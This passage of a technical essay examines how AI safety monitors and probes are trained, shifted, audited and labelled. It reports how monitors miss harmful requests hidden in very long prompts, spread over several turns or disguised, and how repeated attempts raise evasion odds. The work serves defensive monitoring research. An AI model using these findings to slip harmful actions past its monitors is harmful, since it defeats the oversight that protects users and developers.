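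Suppose a monitor in the running example always misses one kind of harmful action, which makes up one in a million actions. Each miss has a regret of 99, so the error adds 99 units per million actions, about as much as 99 reviews would add. A developer could sensibly ignore it. If that kind of action becomes one in a thousand, the same error adds 99,000 units per million actions, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

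### Longer prompts

The best evidence on changed inputs comes from Google's Gemini probes. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short prompts, and tested them on prompts of around 900,000 tokens. The long attacks placed a harmful request among the contents of whole code repositories.

The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. A harmful request of 100 tokens gets a tenth of the weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only a nine-thousandth in a 900,000-token prompt. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it still averages, so enough harmless tokens can outweigh the request. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but a longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless token that scores highly. Google's researchers selected a compromise that averages the scores within ten-token windows and takes the highest window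 average.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 14% | 99% | 0.5% | 63% | 48% |
| Attention | 10% | 88% | 0% | 36% | 43% |
| Attention, highest score in use | 8% | 0% | 44% | 3% | 4% |
| Highest window (selected) | 9% | 3% | 1.2% | 26% | 42% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 1.2% | 29% | 36% |
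| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 9% | 6% | 0.7% | 14% | 21% |

The selected probe fixed the problem with length without any long prompts in its training data. Adding long prompts worked equally well, but training cost 22 times as much. Neither approach solved the problems caused by the other two changes. The selected probe still missed a quarter of the conversations that turned harmful over several turns, even though its training data included 41 such conversations, and it missed disguised requests almost as often as the plain attention probe did. The probe that caught nearly everything was of little use because it also flagged 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

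Poorly chosen thresholds may explain part of the failure on long prompts. The attention probe flagged no long harmless prompts, so a lower threshold for long prompts might have caught some of the attacks it missed. The researchers had deliberately left long prompts out of the data they used to choose thresholds.

These results show that the first premise can fail badly, but not that broad accuracy would solve the problem. Google trained all these probes with ordinary log loss rather than a decision-based loss, and average accuracy on short prompts did not prevent failures on long ones. Data from the new conditions helped, as did a design based on the correct guess that a harmful passage remains harmful however much text surrounds it.

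### A new system behind the same monitor

When a developer turns a chatbot into an agent, a user's attempt to leak protected data may reach the monitor as a tool call deep in a log instead of a plain request. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested how monitors perform when a safety case arrives in an unfamiliar format. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small open monitor, had F1 scores of 66 to 86 on eight tests with prompts and responses, but scored 10 on agent logs and 4 on a test of whether agents had broken a written policy. A version nearly seven times larger scored 8 on both. PolicyGuard-4B, which specialises in policy violations, scored 88 on the policy test and 7 on the agent logs.

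The monitors' confidence was also poorly calibrated. On the unfamiliar formats, the small Qwen monitor's confidence differed from its accuracy by 40 to 49 percentage points on average, so an operator could not have used that confidence to identify the cases the monitor was likely to get wrong.

To improve the small monitor, Pham and colleagues took 1,000 safety cases and had a language model rewrite them as conversations, agent logs and logs of several agents working together. They trained the monitor to classify every version, to represent versions of the same case similarly, and to be confident only where it did well across versions. Its scores rose to 66 on the agent logs and 65 on the policy test, and by an average of 45 points across these and a third test. Training it only to classify the rewritten cases accounts for 32 of those points, so most of the benefit came from the data.

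The training data already contained agent logs in a different layout, so the new formats were not entirely new. Pham and colleagues make no claim about new tools or new kinds of harm. A score of 66 is also modest, since flagging every case would score about the same if half the cases were harmful.

Probes depend even more closely on the model, because they read its internal activity, and a new version may represent the same request differently. The same problem arises for reward models within a single training run, because the policy they score keeps changing.

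### People who look for errors

Suppose a monitor misses one in a thousand versions of a harmful request. Someone who sends one version at random will almost certainly be caught, but someone who tries a thousand independent versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Once people choose inputs for their effect on the monitor, the frequency of an error in past data is a poor predictor of the harm it will do.

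Ordinary training and decision-aware training both weight errors by how often cases appear in training, so neither is designed for a later change in which cases matter. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) points out that most decision-aware methods assume no other agent observes or responds to the decision, and argues that dropping this assumption changes the learning problem. Google's disguised requests give a rough idea of how much the miss rate can rise. The selected probe missed 42% of them, compared with 9% of undisguised requests, even though nobody had adapted the disguised requests to the probe.

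Early evidence from planning problems is mixed on whether a model trained for decisions is easier to mislead than one trained for accuracy. In *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, Farhat (2023) trained models with ten decision-aware methods and one ordinary method, then made small changes to their inputs, chosen to do as much damage as possible. Every model held up fairly well on choosing a portfolio and on finding paths across a map. On a third problem, picking the most valuable items that fit within a limit, many models had learned to make good decisions from predictions that were far from the truth, and those models were more fragile.

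Farhat concludes that a model is more robust when its good decisions rest on accurate predictions. That is plausible, but three test problems are too few to establish it. The ordinary model was among the most robust on one version of the item problem, but it faced only changes designed to increase prediction error, while the others also faced changes designed to make their decisions worse. Farhat also measured robustness by how little the results changed, which favours models whose decisions were already poor.

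Corrupted training data can harm decision-trained models as well as ordinary ones. The survey by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) describes work in which corruption designed against ordinary models also harmed decision-trained ones. Other work in the survey limits how much regret can grow when the labels in use differ from those in training, and reduces the damage by training against an imagined opponent that alters them. Noisy inputs received less attention until recently. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) introduces a decision-aware method with guarantees for inputs that are already corrupted when the decision is made.

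### The price of narrow training

More recently, Lee and colleagues measured what happens when errors that didn't matter in training begin to matter. They used predictions from models trained on the grid task described earlier to choose routes between the grid's other two corners. They also trained models to choose items for a container that could hold half the items' total weight, then changed its capacity. The table gives regret as a percentage of the best possible result.

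| Task | Squared error | SPO+ | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path, degree 2, original corners | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Path, degree 2, other corners | 0.14 | 9.4 | 0.32 |
| Path, degree 8, original corners | 15.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Path, degree 8, other corners | 14.0 | 43.4 | 21.4 |
| Items, degree 8, original capacity | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Items, degree 8, capacity cut to 30% | 4.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Items, degree 8, capacity raised to 90% | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

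Lee and colleagues suggest that the decision-aware methods had memorised good paths instead of learning each road's cost. Squared error weighted all roads equally, so changing corners made no difference to the models trained with it. On the item problem, the decision-aware methods mostly kept their lead, probably because ranking items by value remains useful at any capacity.

These figures give a rough estimate of when narrow training is worth the risk. Let *q* be the share of future decisions that will involve the other corners. At degree 8, where a linear model fits the costs poorly, SPO+ has lower average regret than squared error if *q* is below about 27%. At degree 2, where the linear model is nearly right, the limit is about 0.2%. For PEAR, the limits are about 60% at degree 8 and 15% at degree 2. Broad accuracy is the better choice when the model is nearly right, because narrow training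 then risks a large loss for almost no gain.

The experiment changed the decision but not the inputs, as a new alarm threshold does. Training with squared error still worked because the training data contained the cost of every road. Google's probes, by contrast, had no long prompts in their training data to learn from. So training for average accuracy can help when familiar inputs are used for a new decision, but it offers little protection against unfamiliar inputs.

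A broad model may also use capacity on cases that never arise. For language models, the resulting drop in performance may be small. The monitor in *UNIGUARD* has just 600 million parameters, yet after learning the new formats it lost only 0.35 points on average on its original tests. A probe has far fewer parameters, so broad training could reduce its performance more.

### Broader data or a worst case

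If a developer can anticipate the likely change, the most direct remedy is to add examples of it to the training data. The gains from rewritten safety cases and from long prompts both came from adding such examples. This remedy fails when nobody thinks of the change in time.

Distributionally robust training needs only a limit on how large the change will be. It looks for the model with the smallest loss in the worst case:

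min over models of [ max over *P* with D(*P*, *P*₀) ≤ ε of the average decision loss under *P* ]

Here *P*₀ is the distribution of the training data, D measures how far another distribution *P* is from it, and ε is the amount of change the developer wants to guard against. *3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026) searches for the worst case with a diffusion model, a type of generator best known for producing images. The generator learns to produce data on which the current model makes bad decisions, with a penalty for moving too far from the real data. The model then trains on this generated data, and the two steps repeat.

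The test task was to predict demand for a language-model service and set its computing capacity. Wen and colleagues trained on conversations from 2023 and tested on seven datasets, most of which included coding requests or data from 2024. Plain decision-aware training had an average regret of 0.36, where 1 would mean losing all the value of the best possible decisions. Adding randomly altered copies of the training data lowered average regret to 0.28, and the new method lowered it to 0.16. On the worst dataset, regret for the three methods was 0.68, 0.52 and 0.31, respectively.

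Most of this gain came from the range of data, not from training on decisions. When Wen and colleagues kept the robust procedure but trained on squared error, regret was on average only slightly higher than with decision-aware training, which was better by 6.1%, and it was lower on three of the seven datasets. Even where nothing had changed, the robust method had a regret of 0.05, against 0.13 for plain decision-aware training. This suggests that the plain version had overfitted its 751 training sequences, a risk that *Hidden Representation Clustering with Multi-Task Representation Learning towards Robust Online Budget Allocation* (2025) attributes to decision losses in general.

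The developer still has to choose ε. A value that is too small protects against little beyond the training data, and one that is too large protects against conditions that never occur. Wen and colleagues found that regret rose in both cases. Robustness can also worsen decisions near the boundary. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) includes a small yes-or-no example in which the robust rule could give up some value on borderline training cases but broke the constraint much less often after a shift. For a monitor, the equivalent loss would be more needless reviews. None of these studies tested the method on a monitor, so its value there is unknown.

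### Abstaining and retraining

A monitor can also decline to judge unfamiliar inputs and pass them on. This depends on its confidence reflecting how likely it is to be right. After calibration training, Pham and colleagues' monitor judged 73% to 78% of the cases in unfamiliar formats and deferred the rest. Without that training, it scored higher on the cases it judged, but it judged only 34% to 42%. Even with calibration training, it defers about a quarter of these cases, which is too many for human reviewers in a busy system but manageable for a second model.

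A simple rule about the input can help where a model's confidence is unreliable. For example, a developer who trained a probe on short prompts could send every very long prompt to a larger model, whatever the probe's score. The larger model needs testing on those inputs too. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of Google's long attacks, but the cheaper Flash-Lite missed 55%, so it would have been a much less useful backup.

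Retraining is the remaining option, but it is hard to know when to do it. A common approach is to measure how far the new data have shifted from the old. Liu warns that standard measures of this distance do not suit decisions, and Wen and colleagues' results support this. By their measure, the 2024 conversations and the 2024 coding requests were about equally far from the training data (0.096 and 0.101). Yet plain decision-aware training had a regret of 0.10 on the conversations, lower than on unshifted data, and 0.61 on the coding requests. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) instead tests whether the current decision has become bad enough to need changing.

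*Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) goes further by updating the model after every decision, with guarantees that hold even as conditions change. The method needs the actual outcome of each decision, so a company would need to randomly audit actions it allowed to find some of those outcomes. Collecting and labelling them takes time, whereas a developer can start sending unfamiliar inputs to a larger model as soon as they appear.

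## Where to collect data

Almost every remedy so far depends on labels, which are judgments about whether particular actions were harmful, usually made by people who investigated them. People can label only a small share of what an AI system does, so developers have to choose which actions to label. Labeling only those near the threshold, the obvious choice, can leave the most serious errors undiscovered.

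### What a label is worth

The value of a label is the expected reduction in regret from being able to change the safety decision. It equals the expected loss of the best decision available now minus the expected loss of the best decision after the label arrives, averaged over the possible labels. If no possible label would change any decision, its value is zero, however uncertain the prediction is. Most of the benefit comes from later cases, because a label on one action changes the monitor's predictions for similar ones.

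Suppose an agent's actions consist of 900,000 file edits that the monitor scores as safe (group A) and 10,000 uploads to outside servers (group B). As before, a review has a loss of 1 and a missed harmful action a loss of 100, so the threshold is 0.01.

The harm rate in group B is equally likely to be 0.005 or 0.02. The average is 0.0125, so the best choice for now is to review every upload, at a loss of 1 each. If the developer learned that the rate was 0.005, the best choice would be to allow the uploads, at an expected loss of 0.5 each. If the rate was 0.02, review would still be best. Learning the rate would therefore reduce the expected loss from 1 to 0.75 per upload, a reduction of 2,500 units for the group.

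If the rate could be either 0.3 or 0.9, the developer would be far more uncertain about it, but learning which is correct would not help, because review is the right choice at either rate.

A limited number of labels gives only part of the saving. With 100 randomly chosen uploads, the best rule is to allow the group if none of them is harmful. That happens 61% of the time if the rate is 0.005, but also 13% of the time if it is 0.02. The expected saving is 0.25 × 0.61 − 0.5 × 0.13, or about 0.085 per upload and 850 units in total.

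### Labelling near the boundary

In the two-route example, Liu recommends collecting cost data near the point where the best route changes instead of over the whole range. *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (Liu, Grigas and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a general method for deciding, as each case arrives, whether to label it.

Where to collect data depends on how far the prediction is from one that would change the decision. For each alternative to the current best decision, the method divides the alternative's extra predicted cost by the size of the difference between the two decisions. The smallest result is the distance. For a monitor that predicts a probability of harm *p*, the two predicted costs are 100*p* and 1, so the distance is proportional to |100*p* − 1|, which is 0.2 at *p* = 0.012 and 59 at *p* = 0.6.

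The method has five steps:

1. Label every case in a short warm-up period and fit a first model.
2. For each new case, make a prediction and ask for a label only if its distance is below a set limit.
3. Keep the model and the limit fixed for a whole batch of cases, with each batch twice as large as the last.
4. At the end of the batch, fit a new model to that batch's labels, and rule out for good any candidate model that did clearly worse than the best one.
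5. Lower the limit and start the next batch. The limit shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the batch size, so a batch 16 times as large has half the limit.

The limit can fall because predictions become more accurate as labels accumulate. If a prediction is off by less than its distance from the switching point, the decision is already right, so a label could not improve it. Liu uses the same rule to decide when to stop labelling a kind of case.

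After *T* cases, the method's decisions have at least as good a guarantee as those of a model trained on *T*/4 labelled cases chosen at random. The number of labels it needs depends on how many cases lie near the boundary. Suppose the share of cases within a distance *r* of the boundary is at most proportional to *r*^κ. For κ below 4, the expected number of labels grows roughly as *T*^(1−κ/4). If cases are spread evenly around the boundary, κ is 1, and 10,000 times as many cases require about 1,000 times as many labels. If κ is 2, they require about 100 times as many.

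The method saves labels only when it has a large supply of unlabelled cases to choose from. In one worked example, it needs at most 10,225 labels, while ordinary training needs at least 19,962, but in the proof it searches 268 million cases to find the ones to label. This is less of a problem for a monitor that already handles many cases than for most other uses.

The conditions are harder to meet. All cases must come from the same distribution, and any model whose decisions are nearly the best on average must also make nearly the best predictions on every case. The second condition makes it safe to skip cases far from the boundary, and it rules out a monitor that does well on average but confidently misjudges a small group of actions. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Kääriäinen that, without any assumptions about the data, choosing which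 cases to label cannot be guaranteed to need fewer labels than random sampling.

The method was tested on finding paths across two grids and on setting prices for three products. The table gives the regret from randomly chosen labels divided by the regret from the same number of selected labels, so a figure above 1 means the selected labels led to lower regret.

| Task | Trained on SPO+ | Trained on squared error |
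|---|---|---|
| Path, 3 × 3 grid | 108 | 5.2 |
| Path, 5 × 5 grid | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Pricing | 9.1 | 0.8 |

The figure of 108 comes from a test that suits the method very well, because only 3% of the cases were near a boundary and the other 97% were in easy clusters. In the larger grid, 15% were near a boundary. Although the pricing model was misspecified, it still gained a lot from selection with SPO+. With squared error it showed no clear gain (90% interval 0.46 to 1.5). Anyone using the method should therefore compare it with random labels on their own task.

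A developer with several candidate models can also look for cases where the models would lead to different decisions. If two monitors score an action 0.008 and 0.012, and the decision threshold lies between those scores, that action is more useful to label than one they score 0.3 and 0.9. The second pair of scores differs more but leads to the same decision. For decisions with many options, Liu suggests comparing the ratios between predicted costs and ignoring their overall size, because doubling every cost doesn't change the decision.

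### Boundary cases in safety classifiers

The evidence from safety classifiers is more modest. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to reason about whether prompts and responses were harmful. To find cases near its decision boundary, they had it classify each training example four times. It classified 85% of them correctly all four times. They treated the examples it got right two or three times as boundary cases, added extra copies of these to the training data and trained the model again.

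The average F1 score rose by only about half a point, to 84.8. Part of that gain may have come from the second round of training itself. Reinforcement learning on the same boundary cases lowered the overall score.

This is weak evidence against collecting boundary labels, because Sreedhar and colleagues only repeated labels they already had, which adds no new information. Their classifier also gained little from more ordinary data. It scored 84.2 when trained on 5,000 random examples, slightly more than with the full training set. Their selection also left out examples that the model got wrong three or four times. Some of those were presumably mislabelled, but any confident misses would have been left out too.

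The average score on tests with unfamiliar safety policies rose from 87.1 to 89.3 after the researchers added conversations in which the model had to judge whether an assistant was keeping to its permitted topics. Repeating the boundary cases had not improved scores on those tests.

Choosing which images people check saved labelling work in one study. In *General Hazard Detection*, Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026) collected 3,006 photographs of roads, building sites and warehouses, and had a model judge whether each scene complied with written safety rules. People checked the cases where the model was unsure or its judgements disagreed, while its confident answers could serve as labels without a check. This cut manual labelling by over 65%, and performance was comparable to training on all the labels. But a confident mistake can enter the training data unchecked, as a correct answer.

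### A small doubt about a large group

The monitor estimates a harm rate of 0.0001 for the file edits in group A. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the rate is really 0.05. The average rate is then about 0.0006, which is still low enough that allowing the edits is the best decision for now. If the developer learned that the rate was 0.05, reviewing the edits would reduce the loss from 5 to 1 per edit. Learning the true rate therefore reduces the expected loss by 1% of 4, or 0.04 per edit, which is 36,000 units over 900,000 edits.

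Resolving the uncertainty about group B is worth more per action (0.25 against 0.04), but resolving it for group A is worth over 14 times as much in total. The totals would be equal if the chance of a serious error in A fell to about 0.07%.

Group A's rate is also easier to find out, because 0.05 and 0.0001 are far apart. The table gives the expected saving from labelling randomly chosen actions in each group, before subtracting the cost of the labels.

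| Labels | Saving in group A | Saving in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34,600 | 850 |
| 200 | 35,900 | 1,390 |
| 500 | 36,000 | 2,090 |
| Rate known exactly | 36,000 | 2,500 |

The first 100 labels should clearly go to A. The second 100 should too, because they add 1,300 units there, while the first 100 in B would add 850. After that, there is almost nothing left to learn about A, so further labels are worth more in B.

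A margin-based method would divide the labels differently. At a predicted probability of 0.0001, the distance |100*p* − 1| is 0.99, so once the limit falls below that, the method never collects a label from A again. If it starts with 200 random labels, it will probably detect a rate of 0.05 that exists at the time, but it will miss one that appears later, for example because of an update to the agent.

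The usual way of collecting labels makes this worse. Reviewers already check group B, so the developer gets those labels without extra work. Group A gets no labels because the monitor allows those actions without review. If the monitor is wrong to allow them, they skip the review that could reveal the error. Extra labels near the threshold are worth collecting mainly just below it, since reviewers already see the actions just above it.

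The 1% is the weak point of the calculation, because the developer cannot read it from the monitor's scores. One way to estimate it is from past audits. If audits of 300 supposedly safe groups had found three that were badly wrong, 1% would be a reasonable starting point for the next group. A developer without such a record has to guess, but any guess well above 0.07% leads to the same conclusion here.

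This suggests using several sources of data. Labels near the threshold resolve borderline cases, and random audits of allowed actions show whether large groups of them are as safe as they seem. Neither is good at finding rare, severe misses, so some of the budget should go to searching for those directly. The developer then has to correct for the uneven sampling.

### Random audits

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, simulated what happens without audits in software development, for a decision that resembles a monitor's. An automatic gate scores each proposed change to a product, releases those with high scores, drops those with low scores and sends the rest to a trial with real users. Once the gate is in use, the company learns the true effect only of the changes that go to trial. Schultzberg proves that, without audits, the data are then compatible with any rate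 of harmful changes among the changes the gate releases, from none to all.

The gate in the simulation was designed to keep harmful changes to at most 10% of those released. From the seventh period on, large gains in the score no longer brought matching gains for users, as can happen when developers start working towards the score itself. The gate still released about 19 of every 150 proposed changes, but 31% of the released changes were now harmful.

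The company could watch for the problem without extra testing, using only the results of trials it was already running. This check detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs, and in 4.7% it raised a false alarm before the problem began. It usually missed the problem because most of the affected changes had high scores and never went to trial. When the company also tested a random 40% of the changes it released, the same statistical test detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three and a half periods. The average number of harmful releases after the problem began fell from 59 to 23.

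The company also had to test the audit results for a change in the pattern. When it only added the results to the data and refitted the gate, 31 releases were harmful, and the harmful share of releases rose to 36%.

The number of audits matters more than the share of allowed actions audited, so a monitor would not need to audit 40% of what it allows. The simulated company audited about eight releases per period and typically detected the problem in fewer than 30 audits. But this was a large failure, affecting nearly a third of releases. By the same rule of thumb as for alarm thresholds, finding even one example of a failure that affects one action in a thousand takes about 3,000 audits. The simulation also assumed that an audit measures the true effect with only random error. But a reviewer who approves dangerous commands out of habit would make the audits look reassuring no matter what the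 monitor missed.

Audits have a second advantage when a developer fits a straight line to the results. Schultzberg shows that the information a labelled case gives about the line's slope grows with the square of the case's distance from the average score. Cases with extreme scores therefore help most in estimating how the outcome depends on the score, if the relationship is linear.

Audits need to continue because each new version of the agent or new group of users brings back some of the doubt about group A that earlier audits removed. They don't have to delay the agent's actions, since a reviewer can check an allowed action after it has run. That is too late to prevent any harm the action caused, but in time to change the monitor.

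### Searching for severe misses

Random audits are slow to find harm that is concentrated in a small part of a group. Suppose 900 of the 900,000 edits in group A use a trick that the monitor does not recognise, and all 900 are harmful. The harm rate for the whole group is then about 0.001, which is still too low to justify reviewing every edit. But missing the 900 causes a loss of 90,000 units, and a rule that sent only those edits to review would reduce the loss to 900 units. A random sample of 100 edits has only a 10% chance of including any of the 900.

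Someone who tries to get harmful edits past the monitor may find the trick much sooner. The equivalent for a reward model is to look for bad answers that score near the top, as well as collecting excellent answers.

The model's own uncertainty is a poor guide to where to collect data. *World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) describes this problem for robots' world models, which need data on the actions whose effects they predict badly. A world model estimates its own errors fairly reliably where it has plenty of data, but more data would add little there. Its estimates are much less reliable where it has rarely been tried.

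Their solution adds a generator trained on ordinary video, which is plentiful, to propose situations that could plausibly come next. Another model works out which action would lead to each situation, using only the few features of the scene that the action affects. The world model then predicts the result of each action. The robot carries out the action whose predicted result differs most from the proposed situation, and the world model learns from what happens. Across nine tasks, this made the world model twice as data-efficient, and policies trained with it performed over 22% better.

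For a monitor, the second source could be a different model, a log of past incidents, or complaints from users. Reviewers would start with actions that the monitor scores as safe but the other source marks as suspicious. *World Action Verifier* tested this approach on robot tasks and simple grid worlds, so it is only a guess that it would work as well for monitors. The second source must also have different blind spots from the monitor, just as two stages of monitoring should not make the same mistakes.

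### Correcting for uneven sampling

When reviewers label some groups of actions at a higher rate than others, the labels don't represent the traffic as a whole. Suppose reviewers label all 10,000 uploads in group B and a random 900 of the 900,000 edits in group A. Group A makes up 99% of the traffic but only 8% of the labels. If reviewers find 200 harmful uploads and 45 harmful edits, 2.2% of the labelled actions are harmful, but the true share in the traffic is probably closer to 5%.

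The standard correction is to weight each label by one divided by the case's probability of being labelled. Each label from group A then counts 1,000 times and each label from group B once. The weighted number of harmful actions is 45 × 1,000 + 200 = 45,200 out of 910,000, or 5.0%. A developer can still audit the riskier tools more often, as long as each case's probability of being labelled is recorded and none is zero. Weighting can't correct for a kind of action that had no chance of being labelled, which is another reason to audit at least a small random sample everywhere.

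Large weights make estimates noisy. If the harm rate in group A is 0.0001, the group contains about 90 harmful edits. There is a 91% chance that 900 audits will find none of them, which gives an estimate of zero. If the audits find one, it counts as 1,000. A higher audit rate reduces this noise by giving each label a smaller weight.

Whether to use these weights in training depends on the model. If it can represent the true probabilities of harm, selecting cases by their inputs does not bias it, because the chance that a given kind of action is harmful stays the same however many examples reviewers label. If the model is misspecified, it fits best where most of the labels are. Labelling mostly boundary cases therefore has the same effect as giving them more weight, which is a crude form of decision-aware training. The developer may want that, but it is safer to undo the sampling first and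 then choose the weights deliberately. Estimates of harm rates and false-positive rates need these weights in either case.

An older method called importance-weighted active learning combines selection and correction. It chooses at random which cases to label, giving more informative cases a higher probability, and weights each label by the inverse of that probability. Liu and colleagues explain that it is impractical for decision losses, because calculating the probabilities means comparing all pairs of candidate models. Their method instead counts every unlabelled case as having zero loss. Under their conditions, this works because the remaining candidate models would all make the same decision on those cases.

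Old records can also make the relationship between scores and results look much stronger than it is if a company ran trials only on changes that had already passed an informal check. In an example from Schultzberg, the score explained 60% of the variation in results, but the estimate came out at 100%. One would expect the filter to make the relationship look weaker, because it narrows the range of scores. But the standard calculation subtracts known measurement noise from the spread in the data, and after filtering, the spread was smaller than the noise. Schultzberg's correction requires knowing how the cases were filtered, so developers should record why they labelled each case when they label it.

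### The cost of covering every goal

A developer who does not know which decisions a world model will support could try to collect data for all of them. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) worked out how much data this requires. In their setting, an agent first explores without a goal. It then receives goals in the form of reward functions and must find a nearly optimal policy for each without collecting more data.

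The method first learns a policy for reaching each state that can be reached with reasonable probability, treating each state in turn as the goal. It then collects data by repeatedly picking one of these policies at random and following it. It uses the data to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state, and it can use those estimates to plan for any goal.

With *S* states, *A* actions and a tolerance of ε, covering every goal takes a number of episodes proportional to *S*²*A*/ε², ignoring factors that depend on episode length. If the agent knows a single goal in advance, *SA*/ε² is enough, so covering every goal takes about *S* times as much data. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better. This is because, much as with value equivalence, a model that must serve every goal needs the probability of each of the *S* possible next states.

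With 1,000 states, full coverage takes about 1,000 times as much data as exploring for one goal. If the developer would otherwise explore from scratch for each goal, full coverage is worthwhile only when there are likely to be around 1,000 goals or more. A safety gate that checks for a few known harms has far fewer goals than that.

Even full coverage leaves out states that are very hard to reach. With 100 states, 10 steps per episode and a tolerance of 0.1, the method may ignore any state that every policy has less than about a five-in-a-million chance of reaching. This is harmless if no step can gain or lose more than one unit, as Jin and colleagues assume. If a disaster could cause a loss of 1,000 units, keeping the same tolerance would take about a million times as much data, because the data needed grows with the square of the largest possible gain or loss per step.

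The factor of *S* arises because each state has to be learned separately. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies problems in which each combination of state and action has *d* known features, and both the rewards and the probabilities of the next states are linear in those features. The agent can then apply what it learns in one state to others with similar features, even if there are infinitely many states. Exploring for every goal takes a number of episodes proportional to *d*²/ε², and in the worst case so does exploring for a single goal. The two bounds still differ by a factor that depends on the number of steps.

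Full coverage can still take a lot of data in linear problems. In the hardest ones, knowing the goal does not let the agent skip any of it, but in easier ones it might greatly reduce the amount needed. Wagenmaker and colleagues also assume that the agent knows the right features from the start. More exploration cannot make up for a missing feature, such as whether a file has a backup.

A computer has too many possible states for an agent to visit each one, so a world model of it has to generalize from patterns that many states share. Where such patterns exist, broad data can serve many goals. For example, a few deletions in a test folder can teach the model that deleting a file without a backup is irreversible anywhere on the machine. If an action has effects specific to one program or one company's systems, a developer has to collect data on it separately, and should start with the actions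 that could do the most damage.
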